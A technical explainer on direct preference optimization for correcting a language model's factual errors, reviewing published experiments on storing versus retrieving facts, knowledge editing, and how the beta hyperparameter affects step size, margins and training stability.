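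DPO has a better chance with stored facts, because the right answer may already have a reasonable probability under some prompts.

### Storing by pretraining, retrieving by DPO

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) separate storing facts from retrieving them. They first store facts by continued pretraining (resuming next-token training on new documents), then use preference training to improve retrieval.

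The first experiment used 265 long texts, many of them short stories, from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Llama 3 8B Instruct had to answer four-way multiple-choice questions without seeing the texts. It scored 41.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Continued pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic data about the texts raised the score to 56.2%.

The preference stage used 52,582 pairs. Another model wrote the chosen answers from the synthetic texts, and the rejected answers were the pretrained model's own samples. Correct samples were not removed first, and a judge model that later compared the samples with the stories rated about two-thirds of them as correct. In one pair, the question is how a man alone in a ruined city responds to the Chrysler Building. Both answers pick the right option and differ only in wording and length, so DPO on this pair lowers the probability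 of a correct answer.

The SD-DPO method swaps the two answers in every pair where the model was right, and gives those pairs a smaller weight so that the pressure towards one style of answer cancels out. Suppose the rejected answer is wrong in 100 of 300 pairs and right in the other 200. Each of the 200 swapped pairs gets a weight of one half, so the total pressure on style is $100\times 1-200\times\tfrac12=0$. The pressure cancels exactly only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. The method also adds a penalty if the probability of one of the model's right answers falls below its starting value.

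The table gives the best result for each method across the settings that Yamamoto and Kawahara tried.

| Training | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | – | 56.2% |
| Then DPO on all pairs | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Then DPO, correct rejected answers removed | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| Then DPO with a length correction | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Then SD-DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

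Plain DPO didn't raise accuracy by more than chance could explain, and at a higher learning rate it ended at 47.0%. The third row is the most relevant to correction, because the remaining pairs contrast the reference answer with a real mistake. Training on them raised the score by only 0.6 points, well within the variation between SD-DPO runs with different random seeds.

SD-DPO's advantage depends on when training stops. Across three seeds, its best scores averaged 58.6%, but its final scores averaged 56.8%, only 0.6 points above continued pretraining alone. A developer would need a separate set of questions to choose when to stop.

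Much of the gain may come from the model reasoning before it answers. The test prompt called for reasoning first, but the pretrained model usually skipped it and wrote 28 words on average. At its best point, the SD-DPO model averaged 200. When asked why a character couldn't use his own bathroom, the pretrained model just picked a wrong option, while the SD-DPO model retold part of the story and then picked the right one. This would fit the finding by Calderon and colleagues that reasoning helps models recall stored facts. But the experiment lacked a control using SFT on the model's own correct answers, which might also have restored the reasoning. The longer answers weren't always better. The SD-DPO model consistently got 443 questions right that the pretrained and plain DPO models both consistently got wrong, but it consistently got 303 wrong that both of them consistently got right.

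The second experiment used facts that change over time. For example, Brian Kidd played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal. The model had to name the right club for the period in the question. Yamamoto and Kawahara pretrained three models on paraphrases and questions covering 8,819 such changes, then ran DPO or SD-DPO.

| Model | Rejected answers that were right | After pretraining | Then DPO | Then SD-DPO |
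|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Llama scored 8.6% before pretraining, so about 80 points of its improvement came from pretraining and about 10 from SD-DPO. Plain DPO did the most damage when the rejected answers were most often correct. But it didn't help Gemma either, and nearly three-quarters of Gemma's rejected answers were wrong.

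These results come from one seed, and a judge model graded the answers. SD-DPO also led Llama to write more than 1,000 words in 18% of its answers, mostly by repeating a sentence or two. The judge still marked most of these answers correct because they contained the right name.

Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that SD-DPO improved retrieval and did not add knowledge, since plain DPO used the same chosen answers without benefit. This inference is reasonable but indirect. When the model's answer was wrong, SD-DPO raised the probability of the reference answer, which may also have stored some facts. Calderon and colleagues test whether a model can complete the original sentences. Running that test before and after SD-DPO would help separate the two effects.

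### A bound on changes to stored knowledge

Yamamoto and Kawahara also give a mathematical argument that preference training should leave stored knowledge largely intact. On the reward-minus-penalty objective behind DPO, the reference model scores just its average reward, because its own KL divergence is zero. Since the ideal model $\pi^*$ must do at least as well,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$$

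and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the increase in average reward. In the toy case from the derivation of DPO, the average reward rose from 0.2 to 0.65 with $\beta=0.5$. The bound is 0.90, and the actual divergence is 0.47.

To connect this with knowledge, they assume that the amount a model has stored, $S$, depends only on its distribution over answers. They also assume that $S$ changes by at most a constant $L$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so for the ideal model

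$$|S-S_{\text{ref}}|\le L\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}\le L\sqrt{\frac{\Delta r}{2\beta}}$$

The bound is weak in practice. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the last expression is informative only when $\Delta r$ is below $2\beta$. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 used in the experiments, the average reward must have risen by less than 0.2. The bound also covers only the ideal model, and real training can exceed it. The assumption about storage is questionable too, because training could erase a fact that the model had stored but never retrieved, with almost no change in its answers.

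The KL divergence helps show why learning a new fact requires a large change from the starting model. To answer a prompt with certainty, a model needs a divergence of $-\ln p$ on that prompt, where $p$ is the answer's starting probability. This is 1.6 for an answer that starts at 0.2 and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million.

In the QuALITY experiment, average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 6.3 points during continued pretraining but by only 0.8 points during SD-DPO. This is consistent with the argument, but Yamamoto and Kawahara had mixed general-purpose preference pairs into the SD-DPO data to prevent forgetting.

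### Which stage supplies the facts in PASTA?

An earlier paper from the same researchers seems at first to show that DPO can teach a model new facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 128 Japanese entertainment articles published after its original training data ended. In each of up to seven rounds, the model trained on 200 paraphrases of each article, then had SFT on 50 questions and answers per article, and then had DPO with its own answers as the rejected ones.

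Accuracy on questions from the training set started at 2%. In the first round, it rose to 14% after pretraining, 38% after SFT and 67% after DPO, so DPO brought the largest gain. On new questions about the same articles, the model scored 54%.

Runs that leave out a stage show more clearly what each stage contributes. The table averages accuracy on new questions over six rounds, which reduces the noise from testing only 100 questions at a time.

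| Other training | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14% | 23% |
| Continued pretraining, then SFT | 35% | 64% |

DPO added 9 points when the model had learned about the articles only from SFT questions, and 29 points when it had also been trained on the articles. Pretraining followed by DPO, with no SFT, averaged 21%. So DPO helped, but most of its benefit depended on the other two stages.

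If the published examples are typical, DPO raised the score largely by removing invented details from answers that already contained the fact. One question asked for three songs by the singer Fujii Kaze that topped the chart in Thailand. The SFT model named all three correctly, then added that one had been number one for six weeks in a row, which the article doesn't say. The judge marked the whole answer wrong. After DPO, the model named only the songs. A second example, from a later round, follows the same pattern.

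Using more questions per article helped more than running more rounds. With 500 questions instead of 50, the model reached 82% on new questions after two rounds. The standard version lost some general ability, with its score on a Japanese chat benchmark falling from 4.42 to 3.81 over seven rounds.

### Inserting one fact at a time

The best evidence that a DPO-like loss can insert facts comes from knowledge editing, which tries to change a model's answers to particular questions without changing anything else. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called KDPO, which makes two main changes to DPO.

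KDPO addresses the problem of probability moving to another wrong answer by repeatedly replacing the rejected answer. It trains on each fact for up to ten cycles of eight steps. At the start of each cycle, the current model generates an answer. If that answer matches the target, training stops. Otherwise, it becomes the new rejected answer. In the election example, Jones would become the rejected answer once Jones overtook Smith.

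KDPO also builds the rejected answer token by token, giving the model the correct preceding tokens each time. Suppose the developer wants the model to say that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy", but the model would otherwise write "Rosario, Argentina". KDPO takes "Rosario" as the rejected alternative to "Milan", then supplies "Milan" and has the model predict the country. The model predicts "Italy", which matches the target, so the two terms cancel and that token has no effect on training. Ordinary DPO would also lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which is a correct association.

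Rozner and colleagues compared KDPO with fine-tuning one layer of the network on the new answers alone. The table gives averages after 100 edits in a row.

| Model and method | New answer correct | Related questions correct | Unrelated knowledge preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning | 87.7% | 31.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, KDPO | 90.2% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 93.1% | 50.6% | 32.8% |
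| Llama 2 7B, KDPO | 92.8% | 52.4% | 50.8% |

Fine-tuning without any rejected answers inserted almost as many facts as KDPO, so the insertion appears to come mostly from raising the new answer's probability. KDPO's clearer advantage is that it preserved more of the model's other knowledge, although the scores for this are still low. The model also did much worse on questions that required using the new fact than on the edited question itself.

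DPO can insert a fact without KDPO's modifications. After 500 edits, Llama 3 8B got 85.3% of the new answers right with ordinary DPO and 87.3% with KDPO, on average across three datasets. The more important difference from a normal correction step is probably how intensively KDPO trains on each fact. It used about 29 steps per fact on average, with a learning rate 100 times the one Yamamoto and Kawahara used for DPO in PASTA, whereas a correction run usually passes once over thousands of pairs.

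The success rates may also be too high. One unedited answer in the paper reads "us Blue Jackbers", where the target is "Columbus Blue Bombers". This string would make sense if the model predicted each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. If Rozner and colleagues scored the edited models this way, the success rates overstate how often a model would produce the whole answer unaided.

### SFT has limits too

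SFT can raise the probability of an unlikely answer more directly than DPO can, but new facts cause problems for SFT too. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They classed a fact as unknown if the original model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts across ten versions of the prompt.

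Gekhman and colleagues found that, during SFT, a model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and that learning them damaged its other answers. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on separate test questions fell from 37.5% with early stopping to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. They did not test DPO, which they left for future work.

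Later research has found a way to reduce the damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. With ordinary SFT, Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned to answer 94.6% of the questions about unknown facts, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak.

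They then added a penalty for moving away from a copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts. The model learned nearly as many new facts, and the drop on old ones shrank to about 2 points. This penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in the theory behind DPO. A KL penalty therefore doesn't have to stop a model from learning new facts, as long as the rest of the loss directly raises the probability of the right answer.

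Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar facts. Teaching the model that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece made it more likely to get real cities wrong. Replacing the invented names with random codes almost eliminated the forgetting, even with a million new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports the related finding that newly learned answers can become more probable in unrelated contexts. SD-DPO produced a similar error in Qwen3. On one type of question about current facts, the model got 1,001 questions wrong that it had answered correctly after pretraining, and for 72% of them it gave the answer to a different item in the dataset.

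OpenAI advises developers to use retrieval for knowledge that a model lacks. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. A developer can update a fact by changing a document, with no risk of disturbing the model's other knowledge. The search can still miss the right document, or the model can misread it.

Before building DPO pairs, a developer can sample many answers under several versions of each prompt the model got wrong, a test similar to the one Gekhman and colleagues used. If the right answer sometimes appears, DPO may make it more frequent. If it never appears, the fact could still be in the model, but retrieval is a safer choice than DPO.

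## What does beta control?

Published advice on beta is contradictory. OpenAI, which lets customers set it anywhere from 0 to 2, describes a high value as "more conservative", because the model keeps more of its previous behaviour, and a low value as "more aggressive". He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say the opposite in *SP2DPO*, where a larger beta enforces "stronger updates" and a smaller one keeps the model closer to the reference model. Amazon similarly says in *DPO*, an AWS documentation page for its SageMaker training service, that beta "controls how strongly the model enforces preference rankings".

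Each description fits a different part of training. Beta appears twice in the size of a pair's update, which is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The beta in front makes every update larger when beta is larger. The beta inside the sigmoid makes the update shrink faster as the margin grows. A larger beta therefore pushes harder on a pair at first and fades sooner, as two common values illustrate:

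| Margin Δ | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

Up to a margin of about 5, the higher beta pushes the model harder, as He and colleagues would expect. Beyond that, the lower beta pushes harder, so a long run with the lower beta usually takes the model further from where it started, as OpenAI would expect. *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the push fades faster with a higher beta. It also compared runs with beta between 0.02 and 0.2 at the same learning rate and found that higher betas produced smaller margins.

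Inconsistent notation and naming add to the confusion. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) weights the KL penalty by $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$, so a larger beta there means a weaker penalty. Amazon calls its setting `adam_beta`, although it is unrelated to the Adam optimiser's beta parameters. It's safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

### How far a pair moves before it stops mattering

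The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the margin $\Delta$ reaches $\ln 9/\beta$, or about $2.2/\beta$. By then, training has multiplied the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by $9^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Margin at which the weight is 0.1 | Change in the probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 220 | 3 × 10⁹⁵-fold |
| 0.05 | 44 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹-fold |
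| 0.1 | 22 | 3.5-billion-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81-fold |
| 1 | 2.2 | 9-fold |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3-fold |

A 3.5-billion-fold change is enormous for a one-word answer but modest for a long one, because it is spread over many tokens. Suppose both answers have 200 tokens and no shared opening, and every token contributes equally. A margin of 22 then requires each token of the chosen answer to become only about 6% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less probable.

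The same beta can therefore be loose for short answers and tight for long ones. In the earlier example, where the reference answer started at 0.10 and the usual mistake at 0.60, the two became equally probable at a margin of 1.79. At that margin, the pair's weight is 0.46 with beta at 0.1 but 0.03 with beta at 2. With the higher beta, the push is therefore almost gone before the right answer becomes more probable than the mistake.

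The theory behind DPO supports OpenAI's description, as long as the rewards stay the same. In the toy case from the derivation, the right answer started with a probability of 0.2 and had a reward one point higher than every other answer. Its ideal probability is 0.40 when beta is 1, 0.65 when beta is 0.5, and 0.9998 when beta is 0.1.

But DPO receives only choices between answers, never rewards. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that beta is therefore the ratio of the KL penalty's weight to the amount of noise in the judges' choices. The two can't be estimated separately from the data. A high beta can mean a heavy penalty for moving away from the reference model, or an assumption that judges reliably pick the better answer even when the difference is small. Amazon's term for beta, "inverse temperature", fits the second meaning, since a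 high inverse temperature means less randomness.

### Why a very small beta can also hold the model back

A lower beta lets the model move further, but Kruzhilov shows that when the learning rate stays fixed, the lowest beta doesn't move it furthest, because a small beta also shrinks every update. The first gradient is scaled by exactly $\beta/2$, and in Kruzhilov's runs, raising beta from 0.001 to 0.002 doubled its average size, to within about 2%.

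To predict where this leads, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when the push falls to some small tolerance $\tau$. The tolerance stands for everything that drowns out or cuts off small updates: the noise from using random batches of data, the decay of the learning rate, and the end of the run. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

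If beta is $2\tau$ or less, the push is already at or below the tolerance at the first step, so training should barely change the model. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above $2\tau$, the final margin rises steeply with beta and peaks at about $4.6\tau$. (With $v=\beta/\tau-1$, the slope is zero when $\ln v=1+1/v$. The solution is $v\approx3.59$, so $\beta=(1+v)\tau\approx4.6\tau$.) Past the peak, the margin falls because the factor $1/\beta$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

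Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B for six epochs on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate. The table gives results for some of the betas, measured on held-out data at each run's best epoch. The KL divergence is from the reference model, averaged per token.

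| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.075 | 0.07 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

The model moved furthest with beta between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a tolerance of about 0.0006. The two effects of beta also appeared one after the other. Early in training, the run with beta at 0.01 had larger gradients and higher KL divergence than the run at 0.002, but after the third epoch the run at 0.002 was higher on both.

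The formula predicts the shape of the curve better than its height. At a beta of 0.0025, it predicts a margin of about 430, nearly three times the average that Kruzhilov measured. The name "dead zone" is also too strong. The zone should extend up to about 0.0012, but the run at 0.001 moved a fair distance. Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from these same runs, so their agreement with the formula is not an independent test.

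Every beta from 0.01 upwards lies past the peak here, so OpenAI's rule holds for the values developers normally use. But the peak depends on the training setup. In Kruzhilov's model, halving the learning rate doubles the tolerance, and with it the beta at the peak. Shortening the run should also move the peak to a higher beta. Kruzhilov roughly estimates that runs with beta below about 0.03 ended before the predicted stopping point, so the fitted tolerance partly reflects how long the runs lasted. These runs took about 9,000 steps, whereas one pass over a few hundred correction pairs takes a few dozen. With SGD, an ordinary beta could fall before the peak in a correction run that short, and lowering it would then make the change smaller.

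### How AdamW hides the effect

Most developers fine-tune language models with AdamW instead of SGD, which largely removes the link between beta and step size. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. If a change in beta makes all the gradients ten times smaller, the measure becomes ten times smaller too, and the step stays the same.

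The cancellation is not perfect, because AdamW adds a small constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, to avoid dividing by zero. If $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, with beta factored out of both, the step is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

As long as $\epsilon/\beta$ is much smaller than $\sqrt v$, the beta in front of the gradient has no effect. When $\epsilon/\beta$ is much larger, the step is proportional to beta, as with SGD.

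This happens only when beta is tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that the constant halves the step at the start of training when beta is about $7\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about $10^{-5}$ for another model on HH-RLHF. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback with beta at $10^{-6}$ or below, the loss stayed near its starting value and the model stayed near the reference model. A run with beta at 0.001 clearly learned. AdamW users can mostly ignore the effect on step size when beta is between 0.01 and 0.2.

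AdamW cancels a factor only if all pairs share it, so differences in beta between pairs in the same run still matter. For example, He and colleagues gave each pair its own beta, between 0.03 and 0.3, based on other language models' ratings of how large and how certain the difference between the two answers was. A clear factual error would get a high beta and a debatable difference in style a low one. They describe a larger beta as a stronger update, which is therefore accurate early in training, even with AdamW.

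Raising beta is not equivalent to giving a pair's loss more weight. A pair with beta at 0.3 starts with ten times the gradient of a pair at 0.03. At a margin of about 10 the two gradients are equal, and at a margin of 20 the gradient for the pair at 0.3 is only about a fourteenth as large. Multiplying the loss of the pair at 0.03 by ten would instead make its gradient ten times as large at every margin. A developer who gives serious errors a high beta to concentrate training on them may find that those pairs are the first to stop influencing training.

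### Why loss curves for different betas are not comparable

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A run with beta at 0.01 and a margin of 100 has the same loss, 0.313, as a run with beta at 0.02 and a margin of 50, although training has changed the log-probability gap twice as much in the first run.

Kruzhilov found the same thing in real training runs. Each comparison below is between two SGD runs on Qwen3-4B with the same value of beta times the learning rate. The figures are from the end of six epochs.

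| Dataset | β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.814 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.278 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.585 | 0.008 |

On UltraFeedback, two models had nearly identical losses, but one had moved almost three times as far from the reference model as the other. On HelpSteer3, where the losses were also nearly identical, one model had moved about ten times as far as the other. The win rates of the two UltraFeedback models on a chat benchmark differed by 14 points. The losses were less closely matched on HH-RLHF, where validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

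Choosing beta by the lowest validation loss can favor the run with the weakest training. In one set of AdamW runs, the loss was lowest with beta at 0.015, the setting that had changed the model least.

Developers can compare KL divergence or the margin itself instead. Training software often logs beta times the margin under a name such as "reward margin". Dividing by beta, as Xie and colleagues did, makes the figures comparable. Kruzhilov also computes $-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r)\big)$ on held-out pairs, which leaves out both beta and the reference model. This is also useful for correction because it measures whether the model now ranks the reference answer above its mistake, not just whether the gap has narrowed.

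Kruzhilov's proposed remedy is to change the loss to

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\ln 2}{\beta}$$

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number don't change which model has the lowest loss. But the push is now $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at 0.5 for any beta. In the stopping model, the dead zone and the peak disappear, and a lower beta always means a larger final margin. The two runs in the example above also have different losses, −38 for a beta of 0.01 and −19 for 0.02.

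With SGD, this is the same as ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by beta, so it shouldn't produce better models than well-tuned DPO. Kruzhilov compared the two over eight seeds, with learning rates matched in this way, and found no significant difference on two benchmarks. The benefit is that developers can change beta without also changing the step size. All of these experiments used general preference data and models of about 3 or 4 billion parameters, and trained only small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA), so none tests error correction directly.

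### Why beta sets no limit when the reference answer always wins

In the theory behind DPO, beta limits how far the ideal model moves because judges sometimes disagree. If a share $\alpha$ of judges prefer the chosen answer, the slope of the average loss with respect to the margin is $\beta\,[\sigma(\beta\Delta)-\alpha]$. Setting it to zero gives the best margin, which is the earlier formula for the ideal ratio between two answers in logarithmic form:

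$$\Delta=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With beta at 0.1, the margin is 22 if 90% of judges agree, 46 if 99% do, and 69 if 99.9% do. Doubling beta halves each margin, so in this case beta limits how large the margin gets.

In a correction dataset, the reference answer is always preferred, so $\alpha=1$. The slope of the loss is then $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is never zero, so the loss has no minimum at any finite margin. A beta of 2 and a beta of 0.01 therefore have the same ideal result, in which the rejected answer has zero probability relative to the chosen one.

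Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They also point out that it can arise even when people disagree about which answer is better, because most datasets contain only a few judgements per pair. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three randomly chosen judges will all prefer it about half the time, and the preference will then look unanimous in the data. They argue that standard RLHF is less vulnerable because its separate reward model in practice never learns an infinite difference in reward.

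Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three answers, A, B and C. In the data, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, once each. They trained a small table of scores for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. For every beta they tried, DPO drove the probability of A to 1.

### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the variant that Jaiswal and colleagues used for their physics models. IPO uses the probability of winning itself as the reward, and a probability can't exceed 1. With the same notation as before, the loss for one pair is

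$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The IPO loss is lowest when the margin is exactly $1/(2\beta)$, and if the margin goes past that, training pushes it back. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely at the start, and one is always preferred. Under IPO, the ideal probability of the preferred answer is 0.51 when beta is 10, 0.62 when beta is 1, and 0.993 when beta is 0.1. Under DPO, it is 1 in all three cases.

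The same beta has quite different effects in the two losses. At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, while DPO still gives a pair a fifth of its original weight at a margin of 22. Beta can also have the opposite effect on step size in IPO. Kruzhilov notes that with the loss written as above, the first gradient is proportional to $1/\beta$, so lowering beta makes the first steps larger. Azar and colleagues multiply the loss by beta, which removes this effect.

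A finite target can be too low to correct a mistake. Suppose the model's log-probability for its mistake starts 20 above that for the reference answer. IPO with a beta of 0.1 reduces this gap by only 5, to 15, so the model would still find the mistake about three million times as probable as the reference answer. Making the reference answer more probable requires a target above 20, and so a beta below 0.025. A developer using IPO needs to measure the initial gaps before choosing beta. DPO has no such limit, although its gradient may shrink almost to zero before the reference answer becomes more probable than the mistake.

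Treating the labels as slightly unreliable also gives a finite target. In a variant called cDPO, which Kruzhilov includes in a comparison of losses, the developer sets $\varepsilon$, the small share of labels assumed to be wrong. The formula for disagreeing judges then applies with $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$. At a beta of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the target is 22, more than four times IPO's. cDPO may also suit correction data because some of the reference answers will be wrong.

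Limiting how much the model changes on the training pairs doesn't necessarily protect its other abilities. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that after training on HH-RLHF, both DPO and IPO models did significantly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics, which have little to do with the preference data. Neither loss directly measures how much the model's answers to other prompts have changed.

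### What stops training in practice

No real run reaches an infinite margin, because the margin grows more slowly as the updates shrink. If the network's sensitivity to each step is treated as constant, Kruzhilov's equations for SGD imply that, late in training, taking ten times as many steps adds only about $2.3/\beta$ to the margin. That is 23 when beta is 0.1 and 4.6 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore slows the margin's growth in the always-preferred case but does not stop it.

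The margin usually stops growing because of the training schedule. Developers typically lower the learning rate towards zero over the run, and once it reaches zero the model stops changing, whatever the loss. Before then, noise from random batches can outweigh the small remaining gradient. A plateau in the margin can therefore look like convergence even though the loss has no minimum. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a further safeguard, in which the developer ends the run before the model overfits.

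Two runs with the same beta can produce very different models if they differ in learning rate, optimiser or number of steps. A beta copied from another project without those details gives little indication of how far the model will move from the reference model.

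## Which values of beta keep training stable?

No value of beta keeps training stable in every setting. In published sweeps on language models, the best value has been as low as 0.001 and as high as 5. Raising beta usually makes training steadier, but sometimes only because the model hardly changes.

DPO has no agreed threshold for instability, so a developer has to recognise it by its symptoms. The most obvious is broken text, such as a phrase repeated until the answer hits its length limit. Accuracy on held-out prompts may rise and then collapse. The KL divergence from the reference model may keep growing after accuracy has stopped improving. Two runs that differ only in their random seed may also produce very different models, in which case neither run is reliable evidence about that value of beta.

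### Accuracy that peaks and collapses

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) produced a clear case of collapse on mathematics. They ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 78,000 correct solutions from a larger teacher model, then one epoch of DPO on 53,000 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect solution from the teacher. They tracked accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

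| β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9% | Collapsed |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | Stable |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | Stable |

When the first run collapsed, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both dropped sharply and the steps grew much larger. Xu and colleagues conclude that a higher beta makes training more stable but lowers peak accuracy.

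The table alone doesn't establish this, because the learning rate changes along with beta. Xu and colleagues lowered it to keep the first steps similar in size. That would be the right correction for plain SGD, but they used AdamW, which largely cancels beta's effect on step size. The run at 0.1 may have been stable and slow to improve mainly because its learning rate was a hundredth of the first run's.

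They then tried several learning rates at each of the two lower betas, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ was best for both. Accuracy peaked at 82.3% with beta at 0.001 and at 81.2% with beta at 0.01. This comparison is fairer and also favors the lower beta, but each figure is the highest point on a curve that averages only four attempts per problem, so a gap of one point is weak evidence. The learning rate mattered at least as much as beta. With beta at 0.001, cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised the peak from 80.9% to 82.3%.

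### Earlier sweeps on translation and chat

Low betas had already caused problems in machine translation. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had BLOOMZ-mt, a 7.1-billion-parameter model, translate each sentence eight times. They ranked the translations with BLEURT, a neural measure of similarity, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. Training lasted one epoch with the RMSProp optimiser and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives Chinese-to-English scores on three measures. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and COMET is another neural measure.

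| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

At low betas the model repeated itself, which sharply lowered its BLEU and COMET scores. Its score on BLEURT, the metric used to create the training pairs, still rose. A developer who chose beta by BLEURT alone would have picked 0.3, which reduced the BLEU score by more than a quarter.

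Over-optimisation occurs when the quantity that training targets keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse. In a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, Rafailov and other researchers found that over-optimisation affects DPO and similar methods as the model moves away from the reference model, often before the end of the first pass through the data.

Weakening the constraint improved chat performance up to a point. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback for up to three epochs. They scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, and measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the better answer in held-out pairs.

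| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: pairs in right order | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: pairs in right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
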